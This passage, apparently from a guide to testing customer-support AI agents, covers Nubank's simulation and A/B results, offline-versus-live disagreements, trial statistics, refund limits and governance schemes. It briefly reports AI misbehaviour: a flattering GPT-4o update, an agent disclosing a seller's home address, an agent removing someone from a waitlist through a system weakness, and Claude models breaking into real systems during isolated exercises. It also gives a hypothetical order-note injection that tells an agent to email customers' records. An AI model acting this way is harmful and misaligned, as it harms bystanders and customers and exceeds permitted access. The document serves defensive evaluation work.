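For choosing between versions, the most relevant comparison is whether simulated and real conversations rank the agents in the same order. Five model judges looked for faults such as a mishandled card replacement. These are their average failure rates:

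| Version of the agent | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions, while the simpler simulator ranked the best version last. The correlation with the real results was 0.74 for Snowglobe and −0.09 for the simpler simulator.

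Alcobaça and colleagues call 0.74 a high correlation, but it rests on only four data points. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 26% of the time (p ≈ 0.26). From version 1 to version 2, the failure rate rose by 3 points with real customers but by 22 with simulated ones. From version 1 to version 3, it fell by 4.5 points with real customers but rose slightly in simulation, so a team relying on Snowglobe would have missed a real improvement.

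The same judges graded the real and simulated conversations, so even a perfect correlation would show only that their scores on simulated conversations predict their scores on real ones, not that customers would be more satisfied.

#### The first A/B test

Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor that handles a wider range of card requests. The team simulated five versions, and a model judged whether each transfer to staff was unnecessary. The fifth version had the lowest failure rate, 16.0%, compared with 22.4% for the first. If each version was tested on 250 conversations, as the older agent was, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and more often when a team picks the best of several candidates.

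In the A/B test, the new agent's self-service rate was 4.90 points higher than the older agent's (95% interval 4.08 to 5.71), and its tNPS was 36.69 points higher (32.81 to 40.57). Both differences are too large to be due to chance. The new agent is also unlikely to have raised its tNPS just by transferring unhappy customers, because more transfers would tend to lower its self-service rate.

The test compared a broader agent with a narrower one, so the gain could come from the wider scope, the new instructions or the revisions guided by simulation. Alcobaça and colleagues attribute it to "simulation-guided iteration", but supporting that would require a live comparison of the first and fifth versions of the same agent. The satisfaction result is also based on about 2,000 survey answers, compared with 27,800 sessions for the self-service rate.

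The paper reports that simulation made development 4.8 times faster, based on five versions of the new agent taking 22 days and ten versions of the old one taking 212. But when the team developed the new agent, it had more experience and an existing agent to build on. The old agent's versions had also gone through live tests, which take longer than simulated ones.

#### The second A/B test

In the second test, Nubank looked for an open-weight model, which a company can run on its own computers, to replace GPT-5.2 in the new agent. The team screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, which would have been impractical with real customers. It chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with reasoning switched on, despite one very poor result:

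| Failure in simulation | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5, before revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right details | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Handling card replacements | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

On a plain average of the four rates, Qwen3.5 was worse, at 20.9% compared with 17.2%. The team rewrote the model's instructions to reduce retrieval failures and then launched it. In the A/B test, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69). The tNPS changed by −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55), so satisfaction could have fallen by almost four points or risen slightly. The slowest replies became about 25% faster.

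This is better evidence for simulation than the first test because the agent's job stayed the same. The screen found a specific weakness while it was still easy to fix, and the revised agent did well. But it is one success, and the agent that went live was not the one in the table. Nubank would also need to release a few rejected candidates to a small share of customers to learn how many good ones the simulator rejects.

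Some of the simulator's benefits don't depend on how realistic its customers are. It caught failed tool calls and a setup in which the software couldn't read the model's tool calls. Any simulated customer who asks for a new card could expose such a fault.

### Five agents at the same bank

Gupta and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report A/B tests of five Nubank agents. All figures are in points:

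| Agent | Change in self-service rate | Change in tNPS | tNPS compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

The baseline for the card-delivery agent in the first row could only search help pages and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could track a card and order a new one, so much of the gain probably came from these added tools.

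The card-management row is nearly identical to the result of the first simulation-guided test, and may come from the same experiment or an overlapping one. Gupta and colleagues credit the result to their whole method, including expert-written procedures and calibrated judges. The card-management row is hard to reconcile with the first row, on card delivery. If card delivery was already within 10 points of human experts and card management is within about one, the improvement should be closer to 9 points than to the reported 37. Human experts may score differently on the two kinds of request, or the control group may have brought requests the older agent wasn't built to handle.

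Gupta and colleagues also plot offline results against live ones for the card-delivery versions. The two versions whose offline failure rates fell most, by 20–25 points, gained about 37 points of tNPS. A version with almost no offline improvement gained almost nothing live. This comparison covers more versions than the simulation study and uses customers' own ratings. But successive versions added tools and better instructions together, so the pattern may not hold for two similar versions. The team also dropped unpromising candidates before launch, so those candidates' live results are unknown.

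### When offline and live results disagree

At Keeta, a model's live results got worse as its offline score improved. Jiang and colleagues were training a smaller model to replace GPT-5.4. Their offline score was the average of the pass rate in simulated cases and the share of conversations free of confirmed errors. The first round of retraining raised this score from 93.29 to 94.39, but the gap in live satisfaction between the new model and GPT-5.4 widened from 4.57 to 8.02 points.

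Few customers leave ratings, so the gap could have widened by chance, but the gap itself is harder to dismiss. The retrained model had slightly fewer confirmed errors offline than GPT-5.4 (4.35% vs. 4.60%), yet the share of live customers giving it four or five stars was 8 percentage points lower. After four more rounds, confirmed errors had fallen to 1.97% and live satisfaction was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.4's. The offline score was a reasonable guide over the whole project, but it would have misled anyone who used it alone to approve the first update.

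Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, studied such disagreements across 27 live experiments on an assistant at Meta. Their main test covers 113 comparisons from experiments that ran after they finalized their prediction formula. The raw offline score confidently predicted the wrong direction 31 times. The formula, which combined that score with other facts, including whether the new model belonged to a more capable tier, made no such errors. Its F1 score for predicting clear live changes was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the raw score.

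Most of that gain came from comparisons between models of different tiers. When both models were in the same tier, the formula scored 66.7% and the raw score 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A team choosing between two sets of instructions for one model would therefore gain much less from the formula. The formula also predicts engagement, and its main component is the chance that a user returns within six hours. For the shop, a customer who returns that soon probably still has a problem.

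The choice of judge can cause a disagreement too. Databox, an analytics company, found that model judges strongly preferred two GPT models to Claude Sonnet for its agent, but staff clearly preferred Sonnet in a blind vote. The company rewrote the judges' criteria to match what staff valued. Because the vote was internal, it doesn't show which model customers would choose.

Live tests can also be wrong. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. OpenAI said its offline tests had generally looked good and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model, though some expert testers had been uneasy about its tone. An A/B test that measures whether people like a model can reward flattery, so a larger sample would not have solved the problem.

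Faults can also stay hidden after full release. In March and April 2026, several changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worse. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation because each change affected different users at different times. According to InfoQ (2026), staff used different builds from the public, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic now plans to test every change to the system prompt more broadly, release changes more gradually and have staff use the public version more.

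### What teams do in practice

Few companies publish results as detailed as Nubank's. The best survey is still by Pan and colleagues, who drew their 86 systems from 306 responses collected between July and October 2025. Only 31 respondents described their evaluation methods. Of these, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. With so few answers, the true share using human review could plausibly be between about 57% and 87%.

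Teams often combine these methods. In the interviews, every team with a model judge also used human reviewers. Some teams sent the reviewers the answers that the judge scored with low confidence, plus a random sample of those it scored with high confidence.

Most teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. In 68% of systems, the agent stopped for a person within ten steps, and in 47% it stopped within five. Several teams released their agents to employees first, where errors did less harm and an expert was nearby. Others let the agent only suggest actions, which an engineer then carried out. These figures are from 2025, and today's more capable agents may well work for longer without help.

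Live evidence can also arrive too late to guide a release. One team in the interviews used an agent to prepare insurance approval requests and learned of its mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. A week-long A/B test would miss most of those consequences, so the team still needs experts to check the requests before they go out.

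## How much testing an agent needs

An agent that prepares insurance approval requests needs more testing before release than one that tells shoppers how to descale a kettle. Its mistakes cost more, and months can pass before anyone notices them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, defines risk as a function of how likely a failure is and how severe it would be. It lists features of an agent that affect each. With the number of people served added, the list suggests six questions about a support agent:

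| Question | Less testing | More testing |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent read and change? | Public product pages | Customers' records |
| Can someone undo its actions? | It drafts an email | It sends the email |
| What is the worst loss? | A wrong delivery estimate | A payment of thousands of dollars |
| How long does it run without review? | An employee approves every step | It works through a queue overnight |
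| Who can influence it? | Only staff write the text it reads | Any customer can leave a note on an order |
| How many people does it serve? | 50 employees | 100,000 customers a month |

An agent can do something irreversible without changing any records. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge. Once the buyer has the address, the disclosure can't be undone. In another case, an agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. Neither victim was using the agent, so a team should also count the people who don't use its agent but could be affected by it.

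### What zero failures can rule out

Some mistakes, such as paying a refund to a stranger, are so serious that one in a test should block the release. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) calls such requirements hard gates. It advises teams to set their thresholds before testing, so that nobody changes them to fit the results.

An agent that passes may still make the mistake later. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

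p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. The team can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence:

| Clean independent trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures a month at that rate, with 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

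The true number of failures may be much lower than the last column shows, but a company that has run 3,000 clean trials can't promise fewer than 100 a month on that evidence alone.

One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so after one failure in 3,000 trials the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 630. Fixing the fault and rerunning the same tasks doesn't restore the original limit. The team needs new tasks because it has now adjusted the agent to the old ones.

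The grader also has to detect the failures. If a model judge detects 70% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.7n), and the team needs about 4,300 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The weak judge in Im's study detected about 8% of failures, so a team using it would need about 37,500.

### Many runs of a few tasks

Running 30 tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but it would not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 among customers. Suppose the agent always refunds twice when a customer has paid with two cards, and one conversation in 200 involves such a customer. A random set of 30 tasks has an 86% chance of including none of these customers, and repeating the tasks can't add one. After release, the agent would make the mistake about 500 times a month. A set of 3,000 different requests from live traffic would include about 15 customers who had paid with two cards.

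If runs of the same task always agree, the 30 tasks provide only 30 independent results, and the limit is 10%. If they agree only partly, a common approximation is:

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here N is the total number of trials, k is the number of runs per task, and r is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With r = 0.1, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 275 independent trials, and the limit is about 1.1%. But a team that has seen no failures can't estimate r from its results, so the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of trials.

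Different tasks can share a weakness too. If every simulated customer volunteers an order number, even 3,000 tasks won't reveal that an agent never asks for one. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test, not to those from attackers, who can search for a request that works and then repeat it.

### Limiting the agent instead

Suppose 10,000 of the shop's monthly conversations involve a refund, and the agent has handled 3,000 different refund requests in tests without paying one wrongly. With its $100 limit, the expected loss could still be as high as:

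10,000 × 1/1,000 × $100 = $1,000 a month

Raising the limit to $1,000 would raise this figure to $10,000. The team would need 30,000 clean trials to bring it back down by testing alone, and would have to repeat them for every new model. If only 1% of refunds exceed $100, a colleague who spends five minutes on each can approve them all in about eight hours a month, so keeping the $100 limit is almost certainly cheaper.

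More testing is worthwhile when the agent often needs the permission. If 40% of refunds exceeded $100, approving them would take more than 330 hours a month, and tired reviewers might stop reading them properly. IMDA's framework warns of this fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well so far. It recommends regular audits of the approvals. The shop could slip some invalid refunds into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop four in five, approval prevents about 80% of wrong payments.

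The refund tool should enforce the limit, because an agent can ignore its instructions. Ordinary code is also much easier to test than a language model. The team can check refunds of $100 and $100.01, then two refunds of $60 on the same order, which would get around a limit on single payments. Some evidence suggests that such controls work. When Wang and colleagues replicated real incidents, they recorded no harm if the user had to confirm the action.

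### From answering questions to moving money

The table below combines these factors, the arithmetic and the methods in earlier sections. No regulator has set these numbers. Each row includes the tests in the rows above it, and the percentages are the failure rates still possible when an agent passes every test.

| What the agent can do | Tests to add | Trials before release | Human review | Release |
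|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from public documents | Current rules, outdated rules and questions with no answer | 100 different questions, three runs each (3%) | Staff read 50 answers a week | A small share of customers, then everyone |
| Read customers' records | Identity checks and attempts to get another customer's data | 300 different attempts with no leak (1%) | Staff also read every suspected leak | Employees first, then 1–5% of customers |
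| Make reversible changes, such as moving a delivery date | State checks, failing tools and a test of the undo procedure | 300 different tasks with no serious wrong change (1%), plus ten runs of each regression task | Staff check a sample of changes every day | Silent run, then 1–5% of customers |
| Move money | Adaptive attacks and attempts to get around the payment limit | 3,000 different requests with no forbidden payment (0.1%) | Staff approve payments above the limit and investigate every dispute | Silent run, then 1% of customers with a low limit |
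| Act for several parties | Conflicting instructions, false claims of approval and missing replies | 3,000 different cases, spread across who asks, who approves and who refuses (0.1%) | Someone with the authority to do so approves each action that affects another party | One type of case at a time |

Depending on the stakes, an agent may need more or less testing than its row in the table shows. An agent that only answers questions about drug doses needs at least as much testing as one that moves money. If an agent can pay out only $5 vouchers, it needs less than the fourth row shows.

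A shop can draw most of the 3,000 different requests it needs from its support records. It can also generate tasks automatically by combining small faults, as Sierra did for τ²-bench, though those tasks are less independent. Live conversations also count as trials. If releasing the agent to 1% of customers yields 1,000 conversations a month, three months without a failure would support the same limit as 3,000 trials, provided somebody would have noticed any failure. However, failures in live conversations can harm real customers.

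### Official and company schemes

Singapore's framework is the published scheme closest to the table above. Under it, companies should test whether the agent completes tasks, follows policy, calls tools correctly and handles errors. The tests should cover whole workflows and run repeatedly on varied data. Companies should then release the agent gradually, for example to trained users first or with access only to lower-risk systems. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but elsewhere describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, as in the shop.

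Under the framework, each company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. IMDA's starter kit, which covers simpler applications such as chatbots, likewise advises broader and deeper tests when the stakes are higher but lets each company set its own pass mark. One of its examples is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could pass the full set with 80 unsafe responses. Even one failure of the most serious kinds, such as advice that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

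In October 2026, IMDA also released a kit specifically for agents. Chee reports that it checks whether the agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including the tools, data and permissions it used. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents contributed. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that Singapore was also studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses that month.

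The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. Its high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Article 9 requires testing these systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, but it doesn't set the thresholds. The Act also requires human oversight of these systems and monitoring after release. The shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the list even if it paid out thousands of dollars a day, while an agent that only assessed loan applicants for a bank employee could fall within it.

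NIST has so far identified topics for agent standards and research but has not set levels of testing. ExecutiveGov lists the priorities of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury adds testing and assurance to the list and notes that many companies already rely on NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework.

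#### Levels of autonomy

IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement, citing a scale from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount |
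| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work afterwards |

The shop's agent is at the third level. The levels indicate what to test, although IMDA doesn't attach a set of tests to each one. At the first level, the main thing to test is whether the person notices bad proposals. At the fourth level, the agent has to recover from its own mistakes, and the company needs a monitor that can stop the agent.

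#### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Developers of the most advanced models usually grade them by what they can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reached the "High" threshold needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reached "Critical" also needed them during development, even if OpenAI had no plans to release it.

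In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds two reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI contains the model in an isolated environment with no live internet access. During staff use, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitors it closely. After public release, it also has to guard against large-scale misuse.

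OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers only initial guidelines, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

A shop can use the same form on a small scale. In its safety case, it might claim that wrong refunds will cost less than $1,000 a month on average. The evidence would be the code that enforces the $100 limit, records showing 10,000 refund conversations a month, and 3,000 clean trials. Reviewers could challenge each part. They might ask whether the test requests resemble live ones, or what would happen if customers shared a successful trick online. After considering the second question, the shop might cap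 total refunds per day, since a trick that spreads would make the failure rate from the tests irrelevant.

### Capability, consequence or autonomy

The best argument for basing the amount of testing on a model's capability is that a developer can measure capability before anyone has decided how to use the model. A capable model can also do damage that its users never thought to test for. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during exercises in which they were supposed to have no internet access, so a list of intended uses would not have predicted the harm.

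Basing the amount of testing on the consequences of failure puts the most effort into agents that could do the most harm. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives the example of a clinical application, which deserves less tolerance for error than a customer-service chatbot. This holds however capable the underlying model is, because even a weak model can kill a patient by recommending the wrong dose.

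The argument for basing the amount of testing on autonomy is that autonomy determines whether anyone can catch a mistake in time. An agent that works alone overnight can repeat an error hundreds of times before morning. Autonomy is also the easiest of the three factors to change, since a company can add an approval step in an afternoon but can't make a wrong dose harmless.

These approaches can give different rankings. Suppose one agent uses GPT-6 Astra to answer questions about kettles and sends its replies without review. Another uses a small, old model to suggest drug doses, and a doctor approves each one. The kettle agent is riskier when judged by capability or autonomy, but the dosing agent is far riskier when judged by consequence.

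The consequences of an error should determine how many trials each agent gets, so the dosing agent needs thousands and the kettle agent perhaps a hundred. The kettle agent's capability could still make it dangerous, but more questions about kettles won't address that danger. Its team should instead check that it can't reach the internet or the shop's internal systems. The dosing agent's low autonomy rating is reassuring only if the doctor catches its errors, so its team should test the doctor and the agent together, with some wrong suggestions included.

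### Evidence that deeper testing reduces harm

Tests clearly find faults, and fixing a fault should prevent some harm, but there is little direct evidence that a company that doubles its testing will have fewer incidents. IMDA's starter kit draws on tests by more than 30 companies. Case studies such as Litmus describe how organisations tested and set thresholds, but that isn't evidence that they had fewer incidents afterwards.

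Nubank's second A/B test is among the better evidence for extra testing. Simulation exposed a retrieval problem in an open-weight model, the team rewrote the instructions, and the revised agent then raised the self-service rate. But Nubank didn't release the unrevised agent for comparison, so the benefit of finding the problem is unknown. Other cases show that extra testing can fail if it measures the wrong thing. At Keeta, the first round of retraining improved the offline score while the gap in live satisfaction widened. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did well in both offline and A/B tests.

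A fair experiment would assign releases at random to light or deep testing, then count harmful failures in customer conversations. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 conversations per group, even if the conversations were independent. But conversations with the same release share its faults, so the experiment would need many releases, and probably several companies willing to pool their results.

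Until someone runs a direct comparison, the case for deep testing is strongest where a test can detect a specific, serious failure before release. The evidence for limiting what an agent can do is somewhat better, because Wang and colleagues compared the same incidents with and without those limits.

### When to test again

A clean result applies to the version tested, so several official schemes call for new checks when a system changes. The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the rules, after a substantial modification. Singapore added guidance on change controls in May 2026, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework requires updates when a model's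 capabilities change materially or new integrations raise its risk, and a formal review at least once a year.

For the shop, the triggers might be:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model | Everything, including the 3,000 refund requests and the hostile tests |
| New instructions | The regression set, plus new tasks for whatever the edit was meant to change |
| New tool | Tasks that use it, faults in it, and combinations with the existing tools |
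| New permission or higher limit | The tests for the agent's new row in the table, before the change takes effect |
| New returns policy | Document tests, especially cases where the old and new rules give different answers |
| New language or group of customers | Conversations with people from that group |
| Serious mistake in live use | The case itself and several variants |

A new tool can create a risk that neither it nor the existing tools pose alone. Suppose the shop's agent already reads order notes and looks up customers' records, and the team then lets it send email to any address. An attacker could write an order note that instructs the agent to email them those records. IMDA's framework recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted text can move through the system. For this agent, the map would show a path from the order note to the email tool. The team should test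 that path or restrict the tool to the customer's own address.

When a team raises an agent's limits, it needs to repeat the old trials and add more. If the shop raises the refund limit from $100 to $500, the loss it can't rule out grows from $1,000 to $5,000 a month. To keep that loss at $1,000 a month by testing alone, the team would need 15,000 clean trials instead of 3,000.

Some things change without warning, for example when a supplier updates its model or a payment company changes its error messages. IMDA recommends continued testing after release for this reason. The shop could run 50 regression tasks every night and raise an alarm if four or more fail. If the agent normally passes 98% of the time and failures are independent, there would be a false alarm about once every eight weeks. If its pass rate fell to 90%, the alarm would go off on about three nights in four.
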